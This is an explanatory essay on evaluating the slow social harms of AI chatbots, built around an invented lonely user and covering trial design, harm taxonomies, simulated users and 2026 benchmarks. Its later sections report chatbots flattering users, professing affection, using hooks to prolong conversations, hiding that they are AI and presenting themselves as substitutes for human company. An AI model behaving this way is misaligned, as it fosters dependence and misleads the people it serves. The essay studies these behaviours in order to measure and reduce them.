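# Detecting the social harms of generative AI early enough to act

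## Why the timing of evaluation matters

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or video on request. The most widely used are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which people use for homework, office work, medical questions, news and company. A chatbot can cause harm in a single answer, for instance by giving the wrong dose of a medicine, and developers run many tests to catch such answers. Social harms are harder to test for because they involve the effects of months of use on a person's friendships, beliefs, skills or job. Researchers who study these harms want results while it is still practical for companies and governments to change the product.

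Ruth, an invented user, is a trainee accountant who has just moved to a town where she knows nobody. In January she asks a chatbot about tax rules. By March she talks to it every evening about her day, her manager and a quarrel with her sister. By July she has stopped going to the running club she joined in February, and she consults the chatbot before sending any message that matters to her. A safety reviewer who read the log one reply at a time would find nothing to object to, because the chatbot was polite, got the tax rules right and once even suggested that she ring her sister.

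Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, call this kind of damage an interaction harm, meaning one that builds up through repeated use of an AI system and may not show in any single response. In their example, which is close to Ruth's, someone who relies on an AI companion for daily conversation over weeks or months may start to feel and decide differently, although every reply passes the standard safety tests. Tests of single replies miss this because replies that are harmless one by one can add up to a harmful pattern, and because some behaviour appears only after several turns. For example, chatbots tend to talk about their own feelings, or their relationship with the user, later in a conversation than the opening reply. A tester can classify a reply as warm by reading the log, but finding out whether that warmth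 made Ruth dependent requires measuring changes in Ruth herself.

Researchers have concentrated on social effects in four areas: relationships and loneliness, beliefs, learning, and work. Ruth could show any of them. Her evening conversations might replace human company or help her find it. A chatbot that argues well, or agrees too readily, might change what she thinks about politics, her health or her sister. She might be unable to reconcile a set of accounts with the chatbot switched off. Her judgement on the job might change, and so might the job itself. At work, the person harmed may not be the user. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a biased model's advice and unfairly turns down a job applicant.

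### The Collingridge dilemma

The difficulty of catching such effects in time long predates generative AI. David Collingridge gave the problem its standard form in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, somebody must know that it has or will have them, and somebody must be able to change it. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its consequences to justify restricting it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", he wrote in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018).

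Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, engineers and legislators could easily have changed the car or the rules for using it, but they could not have foreseen air pollution, lead in petrol or driving's effects on social life. Today those effects are well known, but changing them is slow and expensive.

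The dilemma combines an information problem with a power problem, and more research helps with only the first. Even there, effort can solve only part of the problem, because some of the knowledge does not exist yet. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that a technology's form is still changing in its early years, and that its effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. A chatbot's effect on Ruth, for example, may depend on whether her friends use one too and whether her employer expects her to, which no laboratory could have observed before release. The power problem would remain even with perfect knowledge. Everyone might agree on what a product does to its users and still lack the means to change it, or be unwilling to accept the losses that change would bring.

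Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless. In his view, people make decisions about a new technology under ignorance, meaning that they cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He therefore focused on the power problem and advised decision-makers to prefer "corrigible" choices, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it before it does much damage. That means keeping several technical options open, preferring low fixed costs where the cost of a later correction is unknown, and continuing to monitor a technology long after it has spread. His examples of inflexible technologies were nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, which had long lead times, huge units and specialised infrastructure.

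Croy objected that corrigibility costs money, and that how much of it to buy depends on how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody could know. If no one in 1908 could foresee the car's effect on the air, no one could have judged how much to spend on monitoring the air either. The mistakes might turn out to be trivial, or the problem a technology solves might be urgent enough to justify a less flexible route. Croy's answer was that prediction is a matter of degree. Forecasters in 1990 could say a good deal about the electric car because they had the petrol car to go by. He advised developers to keep some corrigible options among those they pursue, and to use the evidence, as it improves, to decide how much more flexibility is worth paying for.

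This seems the better position, and it is the one that gives early evaluation a purpose. A company cannot learn everything its chatbot will do to Ruth from a rough early measurement, but it can learn which features to keep easy to change. People already know something about the harms chatbots might cause, because social media was a recent warning.

### Technology assessment

Governments were trying to address the problem before Collingridge named it. Technology assessment, which began in the United States in the 1960s, studies a technology's likely economic, social, ethical and legal consequences to inform the people who must decide about it. The US Congress ran an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, and several European parliaments maintain similar bodies. In the classic form of technology assessment, experts write a report on a technology's likely future effects. This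 addresses the information problem directly, but the earlier the report is written, the more speculative it is.

Dutch practitioners later developed constructive technology assessment, in which assessors feed what they learn into a technology's design while it can still change, rather than judging a more or less finished product. Regulators, companies and critics negotiate over the design as it develops. Genus and Stirling approve of the method's openness about politics, but they observe that it has mostly involved firms, funders, policymakers and researchers, with citizens a secondary concern. Collingridge had left the same gap, since he wanted affected people to have a say but never explained how to identify them in advance or give them any influence over the outcome.

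### How a technology becomes entrenched

A technology is entrenched when habits, attachments, revenue or institutions depend on it, making it hard to change. Collingridge attributed entrenchment chiefly to interdependence, since other technologies develop around the first and changing one means changing many. From an engineering standpoint, chatbots are about as easy to change as a technology can be, because a company can replace the model behind the product for every user overnight. But they are hard to change for non-technical reasons, and the difficulty has grown quickly.

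OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By late 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard estimated that about 10 per cent of the world's adults used it and wrote that "this speed of global diffusion has no precedent", The Independent reported. ChatGPT passed a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). It took under four years to get there, while Facebook took eight and a half, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. BNN Bloomberg gives Facebook six years, probably because it counts from 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public. ChatGPT now has about 1.2 billion users, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) reports that OpenAI added the last 200 million in two months.

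Habit and attachment are the first things to make a chatbot harder to change. In January Ruth could have lost hers without noticing. By July it has stored her history and her manager's name, and she spends a fixed hour with it every evening. If the company now makes its tone cooler to protect her, she will feel that as a loss and may well complain. Something similar may have happened on a large scale. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, relaying a report by The Information, says that growth slowed in autumn 2025 after a user backlash against a new model, GPT-5. This is thin evidence of attachment, since competition had also increased and users may have disliked GPT-5 simply because it served them worse. Whatever the reason, OpenAI learned that it can lose users by changing the product.

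People start paying for a chatbot after using it becomes a habit, as Ruth does in April. In December 2026, Faisal reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, roughly one in twelve weekly users. (OpenAI's February figure was 50 million, but it excluded business plans, so the two are not directly comparable.) Investors had also bought into that growth. According to Search Engine Land, OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it had 900 million weekly users, together with a $110 billion funding round. If the warmth that keeps Ruth talking also keeps her subscribed, toning it down reduces revenue, and the loss grows with the number of subscribers. Collingridge had noticed that rivals tend to perfect the same design when they could be exploring others, and a company that makes its chatbot less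 engaging when its competitors do not risks losing Ruth to one of them.

Institutions then adapt. Ruth's firm rewrites its training on the assumption that trainees have a chatbot, and does not replace the senior colleague who used to check their letters. To undo these changes, the firm would need a new hire and a new syllabus, whatever the software company does. Search Engine Land reported that businesses already accounted for more than nine million paying users early in 2026. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* describes another route to adoption, in which companies build AI into products people already use, such as Google Search, so a person may become a user without choosing to.

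Finally, researchers lose their comparison group. To learn how the chatbot affected Ruth, a researcher would ideally compare her with similar people who have never used one. Epoch AI, citing a study by OpenAI, notes that 30 per cent of internet users in high-income countries were using ChatGPT weekly by the middle of 2025, and the worldwide total has grown a great deal since. The people who still abstain are increasingly unusual. They may be older or poorer, or object to AI on principle, and any of these could affect how lonely they are. The technology can also affect them through friends and colleagues who use it. Researchers can pay users to stop for a few weeks, but a person who gives up a habit is not in the same position as one who never had it.

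For chatbots, Collingridge's dilemma is only partly right in suggesting that waiting brings knowledge. Over time, effects appear that nobody could have seen at the start, but as more people use chatbots, researchers have fewer non-users to compare them with when measuring those effects.

### What it takes to show an effect

Suppose a researcher surveys a thousand people in July and finds that heavy chatbot users are lonelier than the rest. There are at least three possible explanations. Chatbots may make people lonely. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, which would be reverse causation. Or a third factor, such as moving to an unfamiliar town, may cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. Such a factor is called a confounder, and researchers can adjust only for the confounders they have thought of and measured.

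A randomised trial avoids this difficulty by assigning people to groups by chance. The researcher recruits a thousand people who have just moved and tosses a coin for each to decide whether they get the chatbot or join the control group, which is asked to do without it. Both groups then contain about equal numbers of shy people, homesick people and people with family conflicts. If the groups differ at the end by more than luck would explain, the chatbot is the likely cause. If the control group gets a less chatty version instead of no chatbot, the trial measures only the effect of the chattiness, not the effect of having a chatbot at all.

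The size of the difference matters as much as its existence. Suppose the trial ends with an average loneliness score of 43 out of 100 in the chatbot half and 40 in the control half. Researchers usually divide such a difference by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread around the average. With an SD of 15, the effect size is (43 − 40) / 15 = 0.2 SD. Ruth would not notice a change of three points, but the same change can matter across a large population. If the scores follow a bell curve and a score above 70 marks severe loneliness, about 2.3 per cent of the control half and 3.6 per cent of the chatbot half would be severely lonely. That is 13 more people per thousand users, or 13,000 per million.

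Interaction harms also take time to develop, so researchers need longitudinal studies, which measure the same people more than once. A trial that stopped after a week would have recorded only Ruth's questions about tax. Outside trials, repeated measurement shows whether the loneliness or the chatting came first. This helps rule out reverse causation, though confounders can still mislead researchers. Ibrahim and colleagues complain that most platforms for testing AI with human participants support only a single session. They add that even good trials can miss changes in institutions. If Ruth's firm stops training juniors properly because chatbots exist, trainees in both groups of the trial are harmed equally, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal the harm.

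A researcher learns more by following a user for a year than for a month, but after a year the company may well have replaced the model the user was talking to.

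## Choosing which harms to look for

A trial can detect only the harms that its designers thought to measure. For example, it can't show how much of their social lives users lost over six months unless it asked about them at the start. Evaluators therefore need a list of possible harms before a product has any users. Some ask experts and sort the answers into a taxonomy. Others consider which behaviours might hurt whom, or have people or language models write stories about the future.

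### Taxonomies of social impact

A taxonomy of social impact is a sorted list of the ways a technology can affect people. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues began the one in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023) with two workshops for thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government. In the first, the experts discussed how systems that produce text, images, video or audio might affect people. In the second, they discussed which of those effects could be measured. Thirty more researchers joined at a conference session, and contributors spent a year searching the literature for existing tests.

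The first half of the result covers what an evaluator can examine in a model before anyone has decided what to use it for. Its seven categories are bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, privacy, financial cost, environmental impact, and the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators. The second half covers effects on people and society, under five headings: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment.

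Ruth's evenings with her chatbot belong somewhere in the second half, but it has no entry for emotional dependence. The nearest is "overreliance on outputs", which mostly concerns people who trust wrong answers. Solaiman and colleagues note there that chatbots can elicit "trust and other strong emotions", but the test they mention is whether a model declines to answer questions built on false premises. A chatbot could pass that test and still leave Ruth dependent. The gap is partly due to a sensible rule that keeps out speculation but also keeps out new harms. Solaiman and colleagues included only impacts that researchers had already documented or that followed directly from current methods, and in 2023 hardly anyone had studied people's relationships with generative AI.

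Solaiman and colleagues did not test whether their categories cover the harms that later occur, but other researchers have used the list to check what developers measure. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers published with their models, plus 248 sources published afterwards, on the seven model-level categories. A score of 0 meant no evaluation and 3 meant enough detail to understand the test. Developers averaged 0.77 and independent evaluators 2.64. Only 8 per cent of the developers' release reports mentioned data and moderation labour, and their reporting on bias and environmental cost had declined over the years. One company employee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Reuel and colleagues left out the people-and-society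 half of the list because those effects depend on how a model is deployed, so their audit does not cover Ruth's case.

The tests are just as uneven in the harms they cover. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations published up to December 2023. Ninety-five of them concerned unfair representation or toxic language, and nearly a quarter of those measured the association between two genders and various occupations. The researchers found few evaluations that observed a person using the system, and few that measured harm to human autonomy, even though it appears on lists of harms.

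*The AI risk repository* (2024) lists 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks. No team can test for all of them, so each needs a way to find the few that matter for its own product.

### Working through who gets hurt

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023), short for Anticipating Harms of AI, is a method for identifying possible harms from a short description of a product, such as software that screens job applicants. A language model lists the people the product might affect, including the applicant, the hiring manager, the applicant's family and future applicants. The evaluator then chooses ways the software might fail them. It might reject a qualified applicant (a false negative) or pass an unqualified one (a false positive), and it might do so once or repeatedly.

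A table called an ethical matrix, which ethicists first used for biotechnology in food production, pairs the people with the failures. For each cell, AHA! generates the start of a story addressed to the reader: you are an applicant, the system has wrongly judged you unqualified, and you may be harmed because... Crowd workers and a language model each complete the sentence, and a reviewer sorts the endings into kinds of harm.

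Buçinca and colleagues tried this on five products, for hiring, loans, content moderation, detecting toxic language in staff messages, and diagnosing disease. They collected 4,113 endings from 98 crowd workers and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Only 7 per cent were nonsense or described no harm, and the crowd workers wrote most of those. Changing the failure usually changed the harms. In content moderation, stories about toxic posts that slipped through led to more endings in which groups were represented harmfully, while stories about innocent posts flagged as toxic led to more endings in which people lost opportunities or resources.

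The crowd and GPT-3 found about the same number of kinds of harm, but their lists only partly overlapped. For the software that monitors staff messages, the crowd found an average of 13.7 kinds per affected party, GPT-3 found 14.1, and the two together found 19.2. Some of that gain may come from the larger number of endings, since the combined list drew on six per story and each separate list drew on three. Nine specialists in responsible AI then reviewed the output and found harms they believed they would have missed. They disagreed about whether a team should use AHA! before or after its own brainstorming, and they pointed out that somebody has to read thousands of endings.

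The most telling result for interaction harms is that the kinds of harm reported did not differ significantly between stories describing a single error and stories describing repeated errors. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the wording may have been too subtle, and it was, since in one case the only change was from "a post" to "posts". All five products also make yes-or-no judgements. A chatbot that comforts Ruth commits no false positive, so an evaluator would need different columns for the matrix, such as professing affection, siding with her against her sister, or prolonging a conversation she was about to end.

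Language models also miss some kinds of harm. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, gathered 91,930 news articles about AI from 266 outlets in 30 countries. They gave several models descriptions of the technologies in a sample of the articles and asked for a negative impact of each. GPT-4, though much more capable, missed whole categories of impact that Mistral-7B, a small open model, produced after they trained it on news reports. But news coverage is a poor standard for slow harms, because newspapers rarely report gradual changes in ordinary lives, such as a trainee accountant seeing less of her friends.

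More recent tools start from past harms. *RiskLens* (2026) describes Farsight, which shows developers reports of past incidents involving applications like the one they are building. It also presents a tool that ranks past incidents by how well they match a product's technical, operational and user-facing features. Starting from past incidents keeps the list of harms realistic, but it favours harms that somebody has noticed and reported.

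### Scenarios, and scenarios rewritten to test a policy

A scenario is a short story about how a technology changes someone's life. Scenarios can show what ordinary people expect, which expert workshops tend to leave out. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger asked a varied group of people to write scenarios about generative AI in the news, and sorted the impacts they found into 50 types under ten themes.

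*Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could write such stories more cheaply. Without detailed prompts, the model kept repeating the same ideas. When given only the theme of well-being and asked for ten stories, it wrote nine that dealt with mental harm, two that touched on addiction and none that mentioned physical harm. It produced usable stories for 39 of the 50 types when prompted with each in turn, but people still had to supply the list.

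They then used the stories to test whether a law might make the harms less severe. GPT-4 wrote three stories for each of the 39 types, all set in the United States in 2029, then rewrote each one as if Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which sets transparency rules for AI systems, were in force. A group of 234 raters scored severity on a scale from 1 to 5. The original stories averaged 3.66, and the rewritten ones scored 0.38 lower. The drop was larger for harms to labour (0.63) and politics (0.56), but there was no significant change for security or social cohesion.

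In one story, a reader named Mary cannot escape one-sided political news. In the rewritten version, labels on AI-generated articles prompt her to look for human authors who disagree, and raters marked the story two points less severe. A legislator would need to know whether real readers respond to labels as Mary does, but the story cannot show this because GPT-4 wrote her response. The raters also knew that one of the two versions was a rewrite. Barnett and colleagues offer the method as a first step before experiments or pilot schemes, and it seems useful for that, because a policy that looks ineffective even in a story written to favor it may not be worth the cost of a pilot.

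### Objections to listing harms in advance

In *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, Berman, Cooper and colleagues argue that a general taxonomy cannot show how harm arises, because harm comes from a particular system in a particular social setting. Any such taxonomy is therefore incomplete, and nobody can verify its predictions. They argue that it also steers evaluators towards whatever they can detect in the model alone, and the counts by Rauh and colleagues support this.

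Berman and colleagues also object that listing different kinds of harm together implies that a developer could trade one for another. If a model performs poorly in an Indigenous language, an evaluator would record unequal performance, and a developer could reduce it by collecting more data in that language. Yet some Māori and Australian Aboriginal communities care more about keeping control of their language data than about getting a better chatbot. They argue that which matters more can't be settled with a score, and that the decision belongs to the community. They add that whoever writes the list decides which harms count.

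They propose putting governance first. Affected communities would deliberate about a system and hold its makers to account, using taxonomies as one input. The proposal leaves the practical arrangements to others. Solaiman and colleagues could accept much of this, since they also say that tests without context give only narrow insights. But oversight after release needs a list too. If a parents' council wants to know whether a chatbot has changed pupils, somebody must have guessed what might change and measured it before the chatbot arrived. The objection is stronger as advice about who should write the list and how specific it should be. A list of harms to people who have just moved to a strange town would have helped someone notice Ruth's case sooner than a list of harms from language models.

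Other critics reject anticipatory ethics altogether, which means trying to identify a technology's ethical problems early enough to influence its design. The philosopher Seth Lazar sets out their case and answers it in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The moral critics say that anyone who discusses what powerful AI will do is repeating the companies' advertising and drawing attention away from people whom AI already harms. The epistemic critics doubt that anyone can know these problems in advance. They say forecasters are usually wrong because they infer a technology's social effects directly from its properties and forget that people use technologies in ways nobody intended.

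Lazar concedes much of the second complaint and responds by making smaller claims. An evaluator should identify a feature that makes some specific harm more likely under present conditions, rather than predict what chatbots will do to society all things considered. She should also stay within what he calls the technological horizon, meaning the futures that people can reasonably understand from today's systems and institutions. For example, she could claim that a chatbot that professes affection makes dependence more likely among people with little company, but not that chatbots will destroy friendship. The narrower claim leaves room for the people involved to act differently.

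He argues that conditional claims of this kind do not feed hype. He also thinks critics have assumed that concern about future harms reduces concern about present ones, when that is a factual question. His argument may be fair for public debate, but it is less convincing inside a company, where an evaluation team with a fixed budget has to drop one test to run another.

Lazar argues that people must look ahead anyway when four conditions hold: progress is fast, research reaches the public quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and somebody can still influence them. Chatbots meet all four. He is less sure about AI that transforms every part of society at once. He suspects that it too is near enough to anticipate, but accepts that reasonable experts disagree. Dependence on chatbots is a much easier case because the products and their lonely users already exist.

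### How past predictions turned out

Lazar gives several examples of failed predictions. When capable language models appeared, some commentators expected synthetic content to destroy democratic institutions on its own, but this did not happen in the many elections of 2024. Earlier writers had expected the internet to confine everyone to echo chambers, and targeted advertising to let advertisers control people. In each case, the forecasters assumed that a harm would happen because the technology made it possible.

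Lazar's main example of success is the work on discrimination by machine learning systems. Researchers showed early on that systems for making decisions about people would be biased if used carelessly. They proposed remedies and campaigned against the worst uses, and Lazar credits them with keeping the harm so far smaller than their readers might have feared. He does not measure this effect, and doing so would be hard, because a harm that a warning prevented looks the same afterwards as one that was never going to happen. Judging warnings by whether the predicted harm occurred would therefore count the most useful ones as mistakes.

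A few researchers have compared harm lists with reported incidents more systematically. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 publicly reported incidents, starting from other researchers' harm lists. They reorganised the privacy harms and had to add only one harm that their literature review had not found, "overburdening ecosystems". That is impressive coverage, though coders who start from a list tend to find what is on it, and broad categories easily fit many incidents. They also found that most incidents hurt people who were not using the system, so a list that considers only users would miss most of the victims.

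Developers and researchers have been better at covering the range of harms than at emphasising the right ones. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,863 risks that developers had named in their models' documentation with 967 that researchers had named, and set both against 869 real incidents involving AI of all kinds. Developers concentrated on technical limitations, safety and bias, which together account for over half of the recorded harms. Researchers concentrated on governance, effects on society and loss of human agency, which account for less than 15 per cent. The largest share of incidents involved malicious use and misinformation, to which both groups gave too little attention. Rao and colleagues suspect this is because such harms depend on how people choose to act, which is hard to predict.

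Li and colleagues explain that the databases they used define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over months rarely appear in them. Ruth's withdrawal from her running club would never qualify. The 15 per cent may therefore reflect either poor foresight by the researchers or records that cannot contain the harms they foresaw, and we cannot tell which from these data.

Companies' own warnings are an even worse guide to social harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risk disclosures that companies listed in the United States must make to investors. For half of the incidents, the company disclosed no risk of that type either beforehand or in its next filing. The filings covered 67 per cent of system failures but only 2 per cent of harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of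 power. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had disclosed the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. Companies need to disclose only what matters to investors, so they may have foreseen harms that they did not disclose. But an evaluator who builds a list of harms from these filings will leave out nearly all the social ones.

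### From a worry to a measurable hypothesis

Suppose a team at the company behind Ruth's chatbot worries that a warm chatbot may make people dependent on it. The team can't test this until it defines warmth and dependence and specifies who becomes dependent, how soon and how much. The choices below are illustrative, and another team could defend different ones.

The team first needs a behaviour it can vary. Warmth might mean politeness, praise, remembering the name of Ruth's manager, saying "I missed you", or asking her to stay when she says goodnight. An unfinished story in the style of AHA! helps to narrow this down, such as "You have just moved to a town where you know nobody, the chatbot tells you every evening how much it enjoys your company, and you may be harmed because..." If the harm comes from the professed affection in most endings, the team varies that. It prepares two versions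 of the same model that are both friendly and can both remember Ruth, but only one claims to have feelings for her. Raters who do not know which version they are reading then check that the affection differs and the tax advice does not, because Ruth might otherwise come to depend on one version for its better answers.

The outcome to look for in users is emotional dependence, meaning that they feel distress when separated from the chatbot or feel that they need it. Hours of use are a poor measure of this, because someone might spend a whole evening asking about tax rules. Loneliness is a separate outcome, since a person with plenty of friends can still feel unable to do without a chatbot.

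The team would do best to use a questionnaire that other researchers have already tested, so that it can compare results. If it has to write its own, it might ask people to rate statements such as "I would be upset if I could not talk to it for a week" from 1 to 5, and average the ratings. It should leave out "I find it useful", because any satisfied customer would agree with that. The team also has to check construct validity, which is how well the questionnaire measures what it is meant to measure. One way is to see whether the people with high scores are also the ones who get upset during a two-day outage.

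Ruth went from occasional questions to nightly conversations between January and March, so twelve weeks is a reasonable period. The team measures dependence at the start and every four weeks. They measure it again a month after everyone has moved to the plainer version, to see whether the dependence has faded.

Children are an obvious vulnerable group. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collects 1,331 reported incidents in which AI plausibly harmed or could have harmed a minor, and its categories of harm include manipulation and dependency. But it would be hard to justify giving children a chatbot to find out whether it makes them dependent, so the team might begin with adults who live alone and have moved in the past three months. The team must choose the group in advance, because if it examines twenty groups afterwards, it should expect about one to look affected by chance alone.

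Finally, the team sets the smallest effect worth acting on. Suppose 10 per cent of people using the plainer version would score above the threshold for dependence, and the team would change the product if affection raised this to 12 per cent. That is one more dependent person for every 50 users, so the number needed to harm is 50. If scores follow a bell curve, 10 per cent of people lie more than 1.282 SD above the average and 12 per cent lie more than 1.175 SD above it. To raise the share from 10 to 12 per cent, affection would therefore have to shift the whole curve up by 1.282 − 1.175 = 0.107 SD.

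This choice determines the size of the trial. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a shift at the usual standard of significance, the team needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.107², or roughly 1,400 people using each version. (The 1.96 comes from the significance standard and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent.) If the team were willing to miss any rise to less than 15 per cent, about 260 per version would be enough. Whether one person in 50 is too many is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, which data cannot settle. Following Berman and colleagues, the company should not make that judgement without asking people like Ruth.

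Before recruiting anyone, the team writes down its hypothesis that, among adults who live alone and have moved in the past three months, twelve weeks with the affectionate version of the chatbot will raise dependence by at least 0.107 SD compared with the plainer one. If the trial shows that the true difference is almost certainly smaller, the team can set the worry aside for this group and this length of time. If the estimate is too imprecise to settle the question, the team has not shown that the chatbot is safe and needs a larger trial.

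## Testing a chatbot with people before release

A twelve-week trial is too slow to run before every release. OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in less than a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Developers therefore rely on quicker tests, most of which score single replies to prompts researchers wrote in advance. Ibrahim and colleagues make three criticisms of these tests.

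Single-reply tests miss what builds up over many turns, as in Ruth's log. They also don't account for differences between users, although models adjust their replies to who seems to be typing. Researchers have found that models reply more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English, and that a user's apparent identity affects which dangerous requests a model refuses. Ruth's mood might change the replies too, so a tester who types a tax question in neutral prose may learn little about the replies Ruth gets late at night after a quarrel. Finally, these tests measure only the model's output, so they don't show how it affects the user.

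Ibrahim and colleagues would start instead from a realistic scenario that specifies what the user wants and how she works with the model. She might hand over a whole task, write a report with the chatbot, or chat. The tester then sets out a causal chain from the model to the person. In Ruth's case, training that rewards warmth might lead the chatbot to profess affection, which leads to nightly conversations and then to distress when the chatbot is unavailable. Once an experiment with people has confirmed a link in the chain, testers can count how often the chatbot behaves that way and use the count as a cheaper stand-in for measuring the effect on people.

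Testers must also choose between live participants, logs of real conversations, and simulated users. Only live participants can show an effect on people, but they are expensive, they behave somewhat artificially in a study, and it is hard to justify exposing them to the harm under investigation. Logs show what people actually do, including rare events, but companies hold most of them, reading them raises privacy problems, and they cannot establish cause and effect. An unreleased model also has no logs, so testers must use conversations that people had with older models. Simulated users are cheap and nobody gets hurt, which makes them tempting for research on teenagers or people in crisis, but they may not behave like real people.

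### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person talking to the chatbot under test. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used one to count how often chatbots behave as if they were human. Their tool, AnthroBench, tracks 14 behaviours, such as claiming to have a body, claiming feelings and validating the user. They wrote 120 opening questions and had a model adapt each to eight situations, two each for friendship, life coaching, career advice and everyday planning. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user for five turns from each of the 960 openings, following instructions about the scenario, tone and message length. Three language models then judged the replies, and the researchers counted a behaviour as present if at least two detected it.

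Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues tested four chatbots, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, and found that they had similar profiles. All four mostly built relationships, through empathy and validation, and often said "I". They behaved most like humans in conversations about friendship. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the cases first appeared after the opening reply. This is a good reason to test more than one reply, but weaker evidence that the behaviour builds up during a conversation. If a behaviour had the same small chance of appearing in each of five replies, about 80 per cent of its first appearances would come after the opening reply. The researchers also found that a human-like reply was more likely right after another one. This is better evidence that the behaviour builds up, though some conversations may simply invite such replies throughout.

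The researchers then checked the method against people's ratings. They prompted one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to show many of the behaviours and another to show few, and randomly assigned 1,101 adults to talk to one of them for 10 to 20 minutes. On average, participants rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. So the number of these behaviours a chatbot shows does predict how human it seems, at least for two versions that differ sharply. A 20-minute conversation can't test the next question, which is whether seeming human makes people dependent.

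Raters who read sample dialogues also gave the simulated user 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.47 for the chatbots it was talking to. But simulated dialogues can each look plausible and still, as a collection, look unlike real use. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 real conversations in which people worked on a task with a chatbot, and had seven simulated users attempt the same tasks. The real users typed about 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 typed 659 when told only to be a human user, and 2,102 when given a detailed persona. Simulated users generally praised the chatbot more, told it more about themselves and made fewer writing mistakes. A chatbot that does well with such cooperative users may do worse with a user like Ruth, who types half a sentence and gets annoyed when it misunderstands.

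Liu and colleagues tried giving three models a more detailed persona, and it made the personal disclosures less realistic for all three. UserLM, which was trained on real users' messages, came closest to real behaviour on most measures. It had an advantage, because its training data came from one of the two collections that supplied the real conversations. All the conversations were about tasks, so we can't tell from these results how well any model could play a lonely person over several weeks.

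Simulations are more trustworthy for some questions than for others. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gathers studies that compared simulated people with real ones. In one, people's skill at leading teams of AI agents correlated at 0.81 with their effect on human teams, which is close enough to be useful. Another, with 3,200 participants from 16 identity groups, found that models told to imitate those groups could misrepresent them and make their members seem too alike. This is a serious defect if the test is meant to account for differences between users.

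### Two tests of social behaviour from 2026

Testers can avoid part of the realism problem by using messages that real people typed. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, wrote a code of conduct for chatbots with advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety specialists. Their test covers nine of the rules, including bans on flattery, on claiming emotions, and on using hooks to prolong a conversation. They searched 1.4 million English messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, for openings that had led the chatbot to break a rule. They kept 322 and had models rewrite another 647 messages to make a violation more likely. For each message, they listed the rules that at least one of three older models had broken in reply, which gave 3,147 checks.

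Of the 26 models tested, xAI's Grok-3 broke the most rules, failing 67.3 per cent of the checks. Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, broke the fewest, failing 13.8 per cent. GPT-6-Astra failed 19.2 per cent and Claude-Opus-5.5 failed 28.6 per cent, although both score higher than Grok-4.7 on general capability. Across all the models, the two most common failures were failing to say they were AI when a user seemed to think they were human, and offering themselves as a replacement for human company, each with a failure rate of 63 per cent. Letting a model reason for longer before it answered made no difference.

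The opening messages had been public since May 2026, so a developer could have trained a later model on them. Huang and colleagues therefore held back 229 conversations in which ChatGPT broke no rules in its first reply but broke one in a later reply. Grok-4.7 still came first, but it broke at least one rule in 39 per cent of these conversations, compared with 32 per cent of the single messages. Claude-Opus-4.7 fell from fifth place to eleventh, mainly because it flattered users and imitated casual human speech more often in later turns.

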